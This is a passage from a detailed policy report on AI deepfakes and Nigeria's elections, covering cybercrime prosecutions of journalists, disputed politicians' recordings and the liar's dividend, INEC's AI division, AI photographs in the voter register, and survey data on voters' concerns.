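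The judge sent Ojukwu to prison on 10 November and Soyombo on 1 December, saying that she did not consider bail before hearing from witnesses. Ojukwu collapsed in court. Ede (2026) reported in *19 groups ask Nigerian govt to release detained journalists Soyombo, Ojukwu* that nineteen organisations then asked the Attorney-General to take over the case and drop it, and urged parliament to repeal section 24. The judge granted both men bail on 8 December after the Attorney-General intervened, Fatunmole and Akewushola (2026) reported in *Court grants Soyombo, Ojukwu bail after AGF intervenes in cyberstalking case*.

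Stanley Ugagbe, a reporter at Secret Reporters, had a similar experience in July. Police secretly detained him on 1 July, at first denied holding him, and released him from the cybercrime centre five days later, CPJ reported. Later that month, a court jailed him pending trial over reports about a deputy governor of Nigeria's central bank and postponed his bail application until 21 September, according to *Nigeria jails journalist for 2 months pending trial over corruption reporting* (2026). His lawyer feared Ugagbe would miss his mother's funeral. Media Rights Agenda's *Reporter Arrested Over Investigative Report on CBN Deputy Governor* says one charge alleged that he had harmed the deputy governor's reputation in breach of section 24, which carries up to five years in prison.

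Some of these cases fail in court. The ICIR's *The powerful Nigerians using Cybercrimes Act to hound journalists* describes a prosecution in Kwara State that lasted almost 11 months before a magistrate struck it out for abuse of process and lack of diligent prosecution. Another court acquitted the publisher Agba Jalingo in July 2024, in a case that began in 2022. Defendants can therefore lose months of work and liberty without being convicted. The ICIR has a stake in the subject, because the police cybercrime centre questioned its director and the article's author for more than nine hours in 2024. It also chose its examples to illustrate misuse, so they can't be used to estimate what share of cybercrime cases collapse.

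### Prosecutions over political speech

Authorities have also charged people who are not journalists with cybercrimes. The activist Omoyele Sowore is on trial over social media posts that called Tinubu a criminal, as Ede (2026) reported in *Adeyanju defends Sowore calling Tinubu 'criminal' as defence opens case*. Prosecutors say he knowingly published false information that could cause public disorder, according to Our Nigeria News Magazine's *Court Orders Sowore Remanded in Kuje Prison Over Cybercrime Charges*. He has pleaded not guilty.

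Sowore is also a presidential candidate, and a judge set his bail at ₦200 million in June, according to *Alleged cybercrime* (Tsa, 2026). So the state is prosecuting one candidate for what he said about another, who leads the government. Evidence can settle whether Tinubu spoke the words in the voice notes, but calling a politician a criminal may be a factual claim, an insult or a judgment on his record. A court that treats it as a false message is ruling on political opinion.

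Other cases are closer to the law's stated concern with disorder. In June 2026 the Department of State Services, Nigeria's domestic intelligence agency, charged a man who allegedly used social media to call for a military coup, according to News Central's *DSS Arraigns Man for Calling Military to Oust Tinubu*. If he did, a prosecutor could seriously argue that he was inciting disorder. Chibuzor (2026) reported in *Cybercrime Allegation* that a month earlier the agency brought three charges, including cybercrime and breach of the peace, against a man known as "Justice Crack". Both men pleaded not guilty.

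### The argument for quick arrests

Officials have good reason to fear a forged recording. A cloned voice that seems to admit planning an attack on a religious group could reach thousands of WhatsApp users overnight, and some might retaliate before anyone could show it was fake. After the Otse affair, the presidency warned that "desperate actors" would distort faith and spread falsehoods to divide Nigerians, according to TRT Afrika's *Nigeria arrests man over deepfake audio of President Tinubu* (2026). News Times' *Presidency warns against deepfake videos amid VDM controversy* (2026) reported that the presidency saw a growing number of coordinated campaigns against Tinubu.

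Ordinary libel law would be far too slow to help a candidate whose cloned voice is circulating a week before the vote. Ayode Longe of Media Rights Agenda, a Nigerian press-freedom group, told the ICIR that a civil case can take five to 20 years. He was explaining why rich people prefer to call the police.

An arrest is also too slow to prevent violence that breaks out within hours. Onanuga announced Dennis's arrest eight days after the clip appeared, while the presidency denied the recording within about a day. If the voice notes had been about to set off reprisals, only the denial could have helped. An arrest may stop a suspect from making more fakes, deter others and preserve evidence on his phone. These aims are worthwhile, but they don't justify making someone wait weeks for a bail hearing.

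The accusation against Otse is the strongest reason for caution. If police had acted immediately on the demand of Onanuga, the president's spokesman, they would have arrested a prominent commentator for something he hadn't done. Otse said the clip was part of a paid effort to have him arrested for treason. He offered no public proof, but the affair shows how someone could get a critic into trouble with the police just by inserting a fake recording into the critic's video and waiting for an official to react.

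Press-freedom groups add that fear of arrest discourages reporting even when no one goes to prison. Babatunde (2026), in *The scary criminalisation of Freedom of Expression in West Africa*, argues that people can't hold leaders to account if they must first consider whether a question will put them in a police cell. Banire told CPJ in December that the law allows such prosecutions and that acquitted journalists can sue for damages. Damages might repay a reporter for lost income, but they would come long after the election, and voters would still have missed whatever the reporter might have published before it.

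### Safeguards

The most important safeguard is a narrower offence. Parliament could make it a crime to publish a fabricated recording of a real person, knowing it is fake and intending people to believe it, if it is likely to cause violence or mislead voters about how to vote. This would cover a cloned voice announcing that a polling unit has closed, but not a corruption report, an obvious parody or a voter who shared a fake believing it was real. Development Diaries also wants the law to separate creators from sharers, protect people who act in good faith and set transparent standards for investigations.

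Parliament is unlikely to pass such a law before the January vote, but police and prosecutors could adopt much of the same restraint now. They could stop using the harassment offence against published journalism unless an article contains a threat. Before arresting anyone over a recording, officers could check the person's own accounts for the original (in Otse's case, checking Instagram would have been enough), get upload records from the platform, and look for evidence that the suspect knew the recording was fake.

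The constitution generally requires police to bring an arrested person before a court within 48 hours, as CPJ noted in its report on Ugagbe. A prompt hearing lets a judge ask what evidence the police have and makes it harder for them to deny holding someone. It helps much less if the judge then postpones bail for weeks. Courts could treat bail as urgent whenever a case concerns speech during an election campaign, and set conditions that an ordinary defendant can meet.

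The police, not a candidate's staff, should announce arrests, and a complainant's lawyer should have no part in the prosecution. For each arrest over a recording, the police could publish the charge, the court date and a summary of the evidence, leaving out details that would endanger a witness. Dennis's case would be a good place to start. If investigators did trace the voice to him, publishing the charge and how they traced it would strengthen their claim that they can find the makers of deepfakes. If they have dropped the case, he is entitled to have that publicized as widely as his arrest was.

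## Recordings whose authenticity is disputed

The presidency was very probably right that the Tinubu voice notes were fake. But a politician caught on a genuine recording can say it is fake too, and people who know how convincing cloned voices have become may believe him. The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron named this benefit the liar's dividend. The politician doesn't have to prove that anyone faked the recording, because leaving people unsure is often enough.

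Akintunde Babatunde, who runs CJID, considers this doubt a deeper danger than fakes that people believe, according to the Deutsche Welle report on allAfrica.

### The senator on the private jet

The clearest Nigerian example is a video that seems to show Adams Oshiomhole, a senator from Edo State and former national chairman of the APC, massaging a woman's feet on a private jet. The 30-second clip appeared on the TikTok account of Leshaan Da Gama, a South African influencer and adult content creator, about two weeks after Oshiomhole said on television in January 2026 that food was becoming too cheap. The senator's media aide said someone had made the video with AI to damage him.

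Three fact-checks rejected that claim. Dubawa's *Oshiomole lied, viral video not AI-generated* reports that the tool Attestiv found no trace of AI. Dubawa compared this result with one from an earlier video of the cleric Ahmad Gumi, in which Attestiv had found heavy signs of face replacement. The comparison shows that Attestiv can flag a suspect video, but one example is little evidence of how often it is wrong. A second tool, from the Chinese company Tencent, gave an inconclusive result.

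The Whistler's *FACT-CHECK* reported that five detectors found no signs of AI. One was Zhuque, also a Tencent product, so the two newsrooms may have received different results from the same tool. PRNigeria's *Fact Check* found no SynthID, the watermark that Google adds to its AI output, but that only makes Google's tools an unlikely source. *Fact Check* also relied on camera settings in a downloaded copy. Social media platforms usually strip such data, so this is weak evidence.

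Edo Broadcasting Service, by contrast, was 85–90% confident that the video was synthetic, according to Gatekeepers News' *EBS Morning Drive Flags Viral Oshiomhole Jet Video With Lady As Deepfake*. The station cited soft edges around the jaw, differences in compression around the faces and facial movements that lagged behind the head. But its file's name follows WhatsApp's pattern, so the file was probably a compressed copy, and the station conceded that compression could have caused some of these faults. The station also belongs to the Edo State government, whose governor is from Oshiomhole's party.

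The best evidence came from Da Gama, who wrote on Instagram, "Video wasn't AI but okay, believe your senator." Her income depends partly on attention, and she did not answer Dubawa's request for confirmation. Still, if the video is fake, she posted a fake of herself and then lied about it. The senator's team offered no forensic report to support its account. The video is very probably real, and the original file from the device that recorded it could remove most of the remaining doubt.

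### Two recordings from the 2023 election

In the last days before the 2023 election, a recording appeared that seemed to capture the PDP's candidate, Atiku Abubakar, planning to rig the vote with his running mate, Ifeanyi Okowa, and his campaign director, Aminu Tambuwal. Atiku's aide dismissed the audio as "utter rubbish" two days before the election, according to Arise News' *Ignore Fake Audio in Circulation, Atiku Tells Nigerians*. The party called it "simulated" the next day, according to NewsVerge's *PDP denies purported audio of Atiku, Okowa, Tambuwal planning how to rig* (2023).

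CDD Fact Check ran the audio through a detector called Deepware, which rated it 97% fake. CDD concluded that someone had joined together separate recordings of the three men. Techpoint Africa reported that TheCable's fact-checkers judged the audio a deepfake. These findings differ, because anyone can join real clips in an ordinary editing program without AI. CDD did not identify the speeches or interviews that the clips came from, which would have made its case much stronger. The recording is probably fake, but the published evidence is thin and leaves the method uncertain.

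The second recording surfaced on 1 April 2023, five weeks after the presidential vote, when the news site Peoples Gazette published what it said was a phone call between the candidate Peter Obi and David Oyedepo, the bishop who founded the Living Faith Church. A voice like Obi's asks the bishop to speak to Christians in the south-west and Kwara, and says, "This is a religious war." The recording was damaging because Obi had said he was not running on religion or ethnicity.

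Obi's team gave conflicting accounts of the recording. The ICIR's *Obi’s camp in disarray over alleged phone conversation* reports that one campaign spokesman, Kenneth Okonkwo, called it a "private conversation" and defended what Obi had said in it. The head of Obi's media office called it a deepfake. Obi's media aide, Valentine Obienyem, said someone had edited it out of context, according to TheCable's *LP campaign*. Peoples Gazette's *Peter Obi’s spokesman blames NCC for leaked call with Oyedepo* (2023) reports that he also accused the telecoms regulator of leaking the call, an accusation that makes sense only if Obi and Oyedepo had spoken.

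Bishop Oyedepo told his congregation that he had never campaigned for anybody or spoken on anyone's behalf. His statement doesn't contradict the recording, in which Obi asks for help, because Oyedepo could have listened and done nothing.

The technical evidence is poor. A column in Peoples Gazette, which had an interest in the result, reported that the Foundation for Investigative Journalism had used Deepware and found neither AI generation nor editing. The ICIR also reported that Deepware had found no alteration, but warned that the tool's effectiveness was in question. Deepware is best known for finding altered faces in video, so its results for both the Atiku and Obi recordings deserve little weight. BusinessDay described a "forensic audit" by a Twitter account called Democracy Watchman, and wrote that there was no concrete evidence the audio was fake.

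Doubters asked why the recording began before Oyedepo answered, and why Obi mentioned Onitsha when he comes from Agulu. An app on the caller's phone could start recording while the other phone is still ringing. The ICIR found that Obi had been in Onitsha two days before the election.

Obi threatened to sue Peoples Gazette. In 2025 his ally Tanko Yunusa said that Obi had never intended to sue, and that "choosing not to waste years in court does not equate to guilt", according to Peoples Gazette (2025). Libel cases in Nigeria move slowly.

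Okonkwo's statement is the strongest evidence that the call was real, since a campaign spokesman had a strong reason to deny it if he could. He may have assumed it was genuine without asking Obi, but Obienyem's accusation against the regulator also suggests that it was real. The call probably took place, but it is still unknown whether someone cut the recording to change its meaning.

### Speeches and chants

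Babatunde gave Deutsche Welle the example of a lawmaker who made inflammatory remarks at a campaign rally and then said the clips were manipulated. Deutsche Welle does not name the lawmaker, but the description best fits Francis Fadahunsi, an APC senator from Osun State. Days before Osun's August 2026 election, he led a protest to a traditional ruler's palace in Ilesa, a day after a shooting killed three people. He blamed members of the rival Accord Party. This Day quotes him, in translation from Yoruba, as telling supporters that "if we see them, it is killing".

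Agbo (2026) reported in *Osun poll* that Fadahunsi called the video "deliberately edited". He said people had cut a speech of about 24 minutes to less than two, and blamed the singer Davido, a nephew of Accord's candidate, among others. He did not say that they had used AI. He also gave two explanations of the words. In one, he had told supporters to "kill them by their votes". In the other, which is still a threat, he had warned that his party would retaliate if the killing of its members did not stop.

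Neither explanation contradicts the claim that he spoke of killing, so the dispute is about context and meaning. A detector could correctly find no AI-generated content in the clip without resolving that dispute. The full speech and a few fluent Yoruba speakers would be far more useful.

It is still unsettled whether a January 2026 video of Florence Ajimobi, the widow of a former governor of Oyo State, is authentic. In the video, she seemed to say that the APC would treat the state's 2027 election as a war and use money and federal power against the PDP, according to QED.NG's *It was AI-generated, Florence Ajimobi disowns viral video on Oyo 2027 election*. Her office issued a statement that someone had used AI to change her voice and lip movements, Olawuyi (2026) reported in *Florence Ajimobi Denies Declaring 2027 Elections A ‘War’*. Her office cited no independent test in the statement.

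Her explanation is easy to check in principle, because if someone changed only her lips and voice, there should be an original video with the same clothes, room and gestures but different words. Such an original cleared Martins Otse in the Tinubu affair. Without one, her denial may still be true, but her office's word is the only evidence for it. The OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake Targets Nigerian Political Figure Ahead of 2027 Elections*, an AI-written entry in the organisation's incident monitor, nevertheless treats the video as a confirmed deepfake.

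The president's staff have used the same defence. On 28 November Ibrahim Kabir Masari, Tinubu's special adviser on political matters, said AI had produced several videos of crowds chanting "Ba ma yi, ba ma so", Hausa for "We don't want it", at events associated with the president. NigerianEye's *Masari Dismisses Anti-Tinubu Chants as AI-Generated, Defends Islamic Clerics* (2026) reports his argument that AI can fabricate such scenes, but doesn't mention a test of any clip. His argument applies equally to any video, so it can't show that these are fake.

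Someone could have put a false chant over real footage of a crowd, and a detector that looks for altered faces would miss it. The best check is to look for other recordings of the same moments. If several people in different parts of the crowd recorded the same chant, the clips are almost certainly real.

Tinubu's critics also make false claims about recordings. In October the human rights lawyer Chidi Odinkalu said that Tinubu had not attended the launch of his own campaign council in Abuja, and that the speech shown there was pre-recorded. He cited "un-natural" transitions in the video. Premium Times independently confirmed that the president had been there, which reporters could do without analysing the video. Odinkalu had mistaken ordinary television editing for evidence of deception.

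### Whether crying "fake" works

The main experimental evidence comes from five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults, reported in *The Liar's Dividend* (Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno, American Political Science Review, 2025). Participants learned about real political scandals and then saw invented responses from the politicians. Because the researchers assigned the responses at random, they could attribute differences in support to the responses.

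Researchers tested two kinds of false denial by politicians facing a scandal. One created uncertainty by suggesting that nobody can tell what is true any more. The other rallied supporters by blaming the story on the politician's opponents. Both raised support for the politician across party lines when participants had read about the scandal in text, and both worked better than apologising or staying silent. They were largely ineffective against video. The denials didn't reduce people's general trust in the media.

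This result is reason for some optimism about the Oshiomhole video, and the limited evidence of how Nigerians reacted is consistent with it. The Whistler found that people mostly responded to the denial with sarcasm. Dubawa found that the aide's statement drew three reactions and 11 comments on Facebook in 12 hours, and that its 18 reshares came from the aide himself. But some commenters believed the denial, and people who comment on a senator's scandal aren't a representative sample of voters.

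The American experiments compared text with video, so their findings may not apply to the two recordings from 2023, which are audio. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, quotes the Ukrainian fact-checker Olga Yurkova as saying that audio fakes are cheaper to make than video and offer fewer contextual clues. A false denial might therefore work better against an audio recording than against a video, though perhaps not as well as against a written report.

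Video may also offer less protection now against politicians who call a real recording fake. The researchers collected their data before 2024, when convincing AI video was much rarer than it is today. A voter who has since seen dozens of good fakes has more reason to believe such a claim.

Other differences between the countries could change the result in either direction. Dubawa argues that many Nigerians, especially outside the cities, still believe what they see, which would make a video harder to deny. But voters who distrust the authorities may readily believe that a rival or an official agency faked it. Religion and region also shape loyalties in Nigeria, so a denial that appeals to them may rally supporters more strongly than an American party label does. Survey participants also see the scandal and the denial together, while someone in a WhatsApp group may see only one.

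Researchers could test much of this in Nigeria. They could play participants a genuine but little-known recording of a politician, in Hausa, Yoruba, Igbo or Pidgin, and randomly vary whether a denial follows. They could also add a police statement supporting the denial, to measure how much more credible it makes the denial.

### What a police verdict adds

Police sometimes have better evidence than anyone else. In June 2026 the police in Abuja said that someone had altered a viral video of Peter Obi addressing officers, Vanguard reported. The police traced the video to a 2024 incident, when officers went to the Labour Party's headquarters during a leadership dispute. Identifying the incident is more useful than a detector score, because other people can look for the earlier footage and compare it with the viral video.

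That month, Nigeria's Defence Headquarters said that a video of two of its military chiefs was fake, according to OECD's *AI-Generated Deepfake Video Targets Nigerian Military Leadership* (2026). The headquarters would know whether the men had made the statement in the video, but it would also have reason to deny an embarrassing one.

A wrong verdict from the police would do more harm than one from a party spokesman. If the police ran the videos of anti-Tinubu chants through their detector and wrongly announced that they were fake, Masari's unsupported claim would become an official finding, newspapers would report it as one, and people who had filmed a real protest might fear arrest. Even correct verdicts would help the president if the police quickly declared a recording of Obi genuine but stayed silent about the chants.

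Some evidence suggests that the police don't simply protect the ruling party. Premium Times reported that they summoned Fadahunsi, an APC senator, three days before an election his party hoped to win. But the president appoints the head of the force, so it is harder for the police to announce that a damaging recording of the president is real than to summon a senator.

### An official laboratory and its alternatives

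Fact-checkers can't compel anyone to hand over evidence, which is a strong argument for an official forensic service. They used a free tool to test a copy of the Obi recording from the internet. Investigators with a court order could have asked the phone companies whether Obi's phone called Oyedepo's that day, and for how long. They could also have examined the device that made the recording and kept a record of everyone who handled the file, so that a court could rely on it.

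Such a service would be useful beyond election disputes. In Cross River State, the House of Assembly suspended a member, Dickson Agbor, after a video appeared to show his wife with facial injuries. TheNigeriaLawyer reported that she denied he had assaulted her and suggested that AI might have produced or altered the footage. Police investigating a possible assault need to know whether the video is real, and a newsroom's free detector is a poor basis for deciding that. They would also need medical evidence and a chance to speak to her privately.

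These arguments support a competent laboratory, but it doesn't have to belong to the police. Parliament could create one whose director the president cannot dismiss alone. The laboratory could publish its methods, give each side a copy of the file for its own expert, and report "inconclusive" when the evidence is weak. It should also publish a list of the political recordings it declined to examine, because otherwise nobody could tell whether it was avoiding cases that might embarrass the government.

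Independent groups can already help assess disputed recordings. The Nigerian Fact-checkers' Coalition can compare results from several newsrooms, and WITNESS's experts can examine difficult files. During Ghana's 2024 election, the fact-checking group GhanaFact called a supposed leaked recording of the vice president "likely to be inauthentic", according to PolitiFact. This wording told voters which way the evidence pointed and that it was not conclusive.

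Independent checkers can also disagree, as CDD and TheCable did over how the Atiku recording was made. Mayowa Tijani of TheCable told Techpoint Africa that trust in the media suffers when X's chatbot, Grok, and a fact-checker with more context reach different verdicts. Disagreement is easier to handle when everyone publishes their evidence. In the Oshiomhole case, readers could see that the state broadcaster had probably examined a compressed WhatsApp copy, while the fact-checkers could cite the woman in the video.

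Nigeria can't build a new laboratory before the January vote, but the police could divide the work with outside experts now. The police could use their legal powers to obtain original files and phone records, then pass recordings of candidates to a panel of experts acceptable to the main parties. The panel, not the police, would announce whether a recording was genuine.

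## The election commission's AI unit and the voters' register

In October 2026 Nigerians found suspicious photographs in the voters' register, the list of people who may vote. The election commission, INEC, has since removed 1.6 million registrations and blamed 54 people, but it has not said how many of the photographs were AI-generated.

### The photographs in the register

INEC displayed the preliminary register at registration centres from 9 to 15 October and put it online on 26 October. Screenshots of odd portraits soon circulated on social media, some from parts of Edo State. Other people complained about strange names and dead voters. Ukanwa (2026), in *INEC Probes Alleged AI Photos, Duplicate Voter Records In Register*, also reported alleged duplicate records under a single National Identification Number, and complaints from people who had registered but couldn't find their names.

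The Deutsche Welle report on allAfrica lists duplicate names, dead people and exaggerated facial features as signs of AI. Only the facial features are evidence of AI, because dead voters stay on a register when nobody reports their deaths, and people can register twice without any software.

INEC responded on 27 October that it had already flagged questionable records during the physical display, and that the online copy was the original version without later corrections (Ugwu, 2026, *INEC launches investigation into voter register AI-generated photographs*). The commission is due to certify the final register on 15 December. Publishing the uncorrected list embarrassed the commission, but it also let far more people look for errors, which is the purpose of a preliminary register.

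Three days later Lawrence Bayode, INEC's technology director, said that some registration officers had used their own logins to add irregular records. He said that some of the pictures were AI-generated and others came from "very bad registration". Agbo (2026) reported in *INEC ICT director reveals how AI-generated photos entered voter register* that Bayode did not know why the officers had done it.

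In a second interview, Bayode described one method, in which some people allegedly used INEC's special registration for disabled people with missing or incomplete fingers to create questionable records. *INEC flags 268 voter records over suspected AI-generated photos* (Innocent, 2026), a story in the Nigerian newspaper The Sun, reported 268 flagged records.

That number is probably a thousand times too small. On 9 November INEC's chairman, Joash Amupitan, said the commission had reviewed 268,000 cases after public complaints. It invalidated 217,722 and cleared 50,278, Premium Times reported. The complaints covered every kind of irregularity, so this total is not a count of AI photographs either. Nearly a fifth of the cases were valid registrations, and those people could have lost their vote if INEC had deleted every suspicious record without checking.

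INEC's biometric system had separately flagged 1,545,052 of the 11,088,238 records from the 2025–26 registration exercise. The commission removed 1,608,660 records, or 14.5% of the total. An earlier exercise suggests that AI had little to do with most of them. In 2021 and 2022, before AI image generators were in common use, the same system identified 2.78 million invalid entries among about 12.3 million registrations, or 23%.

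Amupitan also said that many of the suspicious photographs on social media came from records made between 2011 and 2023. AI is unlikely to explain most of these, unless someone replaced the pictures later. A strange portrait from 2011 is more likely to be a bad webcam picture or a photograph of the wrong person.

Still, some AI photographs got into the register. INEC commissioner Mohammed Haruna said on 11 November that there had been "a lot of AI-generated photographs" and that the commission had taken them down, according to Leadership, another Nigerian newspaper. This is fairly good evidence, because INEC had good reason to play the problem down. But Haruna gave no number, and there is no public sign that anyone outside the commission has tested the pictures.

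Amupitan said the 54 people, in ten states, could face prosecution. INEC presumably traced them partly through their logins. A login identifies the account that added a record, but someone else may have used that account, as the suspects in the MTN billing case allegedly did with staff credentials. A prosecutor would need more evidence, such as the registration device, witnesses or messages about payment.

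Bayode said INEC will keep genuine portraits that a phone's AI has enhanced. This is fair to voters who may not know that their phone smooths their skin, but it means INEC must distinguish an enhanced face from an invented one. A detector may flag both, so asking the registrant to appear in person would be much more reliable.

### How a false entry could become a vote

Two systems use the register's photographs and fingerprints. The Automated Biometric Identification System (ABIS) compares each new registration with the others to find people who have registered more than once. At the polling unit, officials use a handheld device called the Bimodal Voter Accreditation System (BVAS) to check that a voter is the person in a particular record.

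On election day, a voter presents a permanent voter card and an official finds the matching record on the BVAS. The voter then places a finger on the device. If the fingerprint check fails, the device photographs the voter's face and compares it with the picture in the register.

A completely invented face is therefore hard to vote with, because nobody looks like it. Registering a real person's face under several names is more dangerous. The BVAS would match that person to each record, since it doesn't check how many records a person has. ABIS is meant to find the duplicates. Someone could try to use AI to alter each portrait just enough that ABIS misses the duplicates but the BVAS still accepts the voter, though nobody has shown that this happened in Nigeria.

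Abuse of special registration removes the fingerprints from both checks, and an invented face with no fingerprints may match nothing else in the ABIS database. INEC says ABIS did find such records, perhaps because officers reused the same face or because staff noticed an implausible number of voters without fingers under one login. Records with a different face each time, spread thinly over many logins, would be much harder to find.

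Other safeguards remain. Someone has to obtain a voter card for the false record, party agents watch the queue, and officials ink voters' fingers to stop them voting twice. The BVAS also counts the voters it accredits. Under the Electoral Act 2022, officials had to cancel a polling unit's result if it contained more votes than accredited voters, so a corrupt official couldn't just add ballots for the invented names. The official would also have to get the device to accredit people under those names, or get colleagues to ignore its count.

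These safeguards depend on polling staff and the time available. INEC plans to recruit about 700,000 temporary workers for each of the two election days. It is also buying about 57,000 new BVAS devices and has cut the number of voters assigned to each from 1,250 to 850, Premium Times reported. INEC expects to accredit each voter in one to two minutes. If turnout matched Ekiti's 38.7%, a device with 850 voters would have to process about 329 people, which would take five and a half hours at one minute each and 11 hours at two. Polls were open for six hours in 2023, so slow devices could put officials under pressure to skip checks.

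Together, the checks make it unlikely that AI photographs alone could produce many fraudulent votes. But false names still inflate the register, which makes turnout look lower than it was. A losing candidate can also use the screenshots to argue that the whole election was rigged.

Cleaning the register has risks too. If INEC removes a genuine voter by mistake, that person will have only about a month between certification and the presidential vote to get the error corrected. Someone with worn fingerprints and a heavily enhanced portrait could stay on the register and still fail both BVAS checks.

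### The AI division

INEC approved its AI division on 22 May 2025, according to the statement that Arise News published at the time. The division therefore existed well before the suspicious photographs became public, and it did not prevent them from entering the register. The Deutsche Welle report nevertheless presents it as a response to the photographs, and Premium Times covered it as news in late November 2026.

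Arizona State University's *Country Profile* gives the fullest description of INEC's AI division. It is a case study by International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy, and is based mainly on interviews with INEC's experts. The division is one of four in the technology department. It advises the whole commission on AI, coordinates spending on technology and drafts proposals for new tools. A committee on technology and the voter register reviews each proposal, and the full commission must approve it. INEC has also proposed an ethics committee that would include members from civil society. No figures for the division's staff or budget are public.

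Most of its tools are plans, as this table shows.

| Tool | Purpose | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ABIS | Finds duplicate and invalid registrations | In use since at least the 2021–22 exercise |
| Results checker | Compares a polling unit's official result sheet with the figure sent to INEC's public results portal | INEC said in September 2026 that deployment had begun |
| Disinformation Detection Platform | Scans social media and news sites and alerts fact-checkers | In development |
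| AskINEC | Answers voters' questions from approved INEC documents | Demonstration available, initially in English |
| Resource planning tool | Predicts turnout and the staff and materials each polling unit needs | Under consideration |
| Staff research system | Answers employees' questions from internal documents | In development |

International IDEA gathered its information by about March 2026, so some of these tools may have advanced since. But ABIS, the only one with a long record of use, predates the division. TechCabal reported that, six months before the polls, the unit had launched no major programme. In late November Amupitan's spokesman still said that INEC was strengthening its capacity to detect deepfakes, a weaker claim than that it has a working detector.

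The results checker may be useful, but not against forgeries on social media. It checks INEC's own records for discrepancies, so it would not have detected the altered Osun result sheet. Fact-checkers exposed that forgery using the original on INEC's portal. During the 2023 election, a configuration error stopped presidential results from uploading to the portal, which was also slow and unstable. Keeping the portal running in January would probably do more against forged results than any deepfake detector.

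INEC's technology policy, in force since September 2025, requires testing and human verification for AI, and the commission must approve a report on a pilot before it uses a tool nationwide, according to EconoTimes' *Nigeria's INEC Sets Human Checks for Election AI Ahead of 2027 Vote* (2026). It is unclear whether the results checker has passed this step. A separate AI policy was still unfinished in November, Haruna said.

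The commission also plans to have professional bodies, including the Nigeria Computer Society, review its systems. It would publish the results of independent tests but withhold technical details that might help an attacker. The police could do the same for the tool behind their 99% claim.

### Work with police, companies and fact-checkers

INEC and the police meet in an inter-agency committee on election security. INEC has promised to work more closely with fact-checkers, the media and civil society, but it has not published a procedure for handling a suspected fake. A fact-checker who finds a recording of a cloned voice announcing that the election is postponed needs to know whom to call, how quickly INEC will answer, and whether it will issue a denial in the language of the recording.

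Amupitan told editors in September that INEC had held talks with senior executives of Microsoft and Google on cybersecurity, cloud systems and reducing threats, The Sun reported. The talks may help protect the commission's computers, but neither company owns WhatsApp, Facebook, X or TikTok, where most of the fakes in the Nigerian cases spread. TikTok and INEC were listed as partners in an AI forum that the observer group Yiaga Africa scheduled for October, but partnering on a forum is not an agreement on how fast to remove fakes.

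At the end of that forum, Yiaga awarded ₦13 million to a team that wants to build a tool for verifying election observers' reports. The team also plans to add a deepfake detector whose results people would review. EconoTimes notes that Yiaga did not say INEC had adopted the tool.

### What the SBM survey found

SB Morgen Intelligence (SBM) surveyed 829 people in April and May 2026, in eight states covering all six of Nigeria's regions. According to SBM's *The Algorithm and the Ballot Box*, 66.5% of respondents were extremely or very concerned about AI-generated political misinformation, and about 52% named social media as their main source of political news.

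TechCabal reported that 53.3% of respondents said they compared political claims with other news sources, 20.9% said they searched online, and about 12% said they did not verify claims at all. Respondents probably overstated how much they check, since people like to describe themselves as careful.

In the South East, SBM found that 82.5% of respondents relied mainly on social media, 42.7% did not verify claims, and only 38.9% were concerned about AI. More than half of the respondents there did check claims, which contradicts SBM's description of the South East as a zone where "almost no one cross-checks" what they read.

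The regional figures are also uncertain. SBM interviewed people in only eight of Nigeria's 36 states, and its summary names neither the states nor the sampling method. If it interviewed equal numbers in each state and only one was in the South East, the results for that region rest on about 104 people. Even a random sample of that size has a margin of error of nearly ten percentage points, and one state may not resemble its neighbours.

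Another reason for caution is that those 104 people, one-eighth of the sample, would include about 44 of the roughly 100 non-checkers in the whole survey. The South East may really be that different, but SBM may also have surveyed an unusual group there or defined non-checking differently in the two figures.

When asked about foreign influence, 35.7% of respondents named the United States, 11% China and 7.5% Britain. SBM says "Anglo-American influence" accounts for more than half of the concern, but only if the 11.9% who answered "Dollar" are included. The answers measure public suspicion rather than actual influence campaigns. Researchers have mostly documented Russian campaigns, but Russia was not among the three countries respondents named most.

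SBM's most important criticism of INEC is that the commission's monitoring is "almost entirely English-language-based". This was a conclusion of the study, but the 829 voters surveyed could not have told SBM this, and neither SBM's summary nor TechCabal's article explains how SBM established it. It is plausible, because INEC planned to launch its chatbot in English and add Hausa, Yoruba, Igbo and Pidgin later. If SBM is right, a fake recorded announcement in Hausa about a polling unit could circulate for hours before INEC knew about it, and buying a detector would not help INEC find it.

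INEC could quickly reduce the problem by using its temporary election workers, who live all over the country and between them speak most of its languages. The commission could give them one number for forwarding suspicious messages and have speakers of the main languages ready to record corrections.

### Too many regulators, too little data

Even after INEC identifies a fake, it needs other agencies and the platforms to act. Nigerian regulators discussed this problem in Lagos on 12 and 13 May 2026, at a meeting organised by groups including UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural agency, and Media Rights Agenda. INEC and the police cybercrime unit attended. *Meeting of Nigerian Regulators on Information Integrity* (Alor and Eweje, 2026) reports that no single agency regulates platforms in Nigeria, and that participants found overlapping responsibilities for platform governance, access to data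 versus privacy, and the response to elections and crises.

A forged video of an INEC official postponing the vote would involve several agencies. INEC would know whether the announcement was true. The National Information Technology Development Agency has set up its own election monitoring room and direct channels to technology companies. The broadcasting regulator would deal with any television station that repeated the claim, and the police would look for the person who made the video. TikTok might hear from none of them if each assumes that another has contacted it, or it might receive different requests from all of them and not know which to follow.

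Participants recommended choosing a lead agency in advance for each type of emergency, with joint procedures and rapid-response teams. INEC is the obvious choice for false claims about voting procedures, because it can give a definitive answer without analysing the video. It would be a poor choice for a disputed recording of a candidate, because it has no special knowledge of the recording.

Platform data is harder to obtain. The participants complained that global platforms are opaque, respond slowly and moderate content in Nigerian languages poorly. Police need account records to identify phone farms, and researchers need figures on how far a fake has spread. Better access would help least with WhatsApp, because its messages are encrypted. The participants also favoured negotiating with platforms jointly through ECOWAS and the African Union. This might give Nigeria more influence but is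 unlikely to produce an agreement before January.

Some of the agencies that matter most for these questions were invited to the meeting but did not attend: the data protection commission, the telecoms regulator and the national security adviser's office. The list of invited institutions includes no platform company. Without the data protection commission, the meeting could not settle what the police may lawfully request about a user. The telecoms regulator is the agency best placed to help trace the SIM cards in a phone farm.
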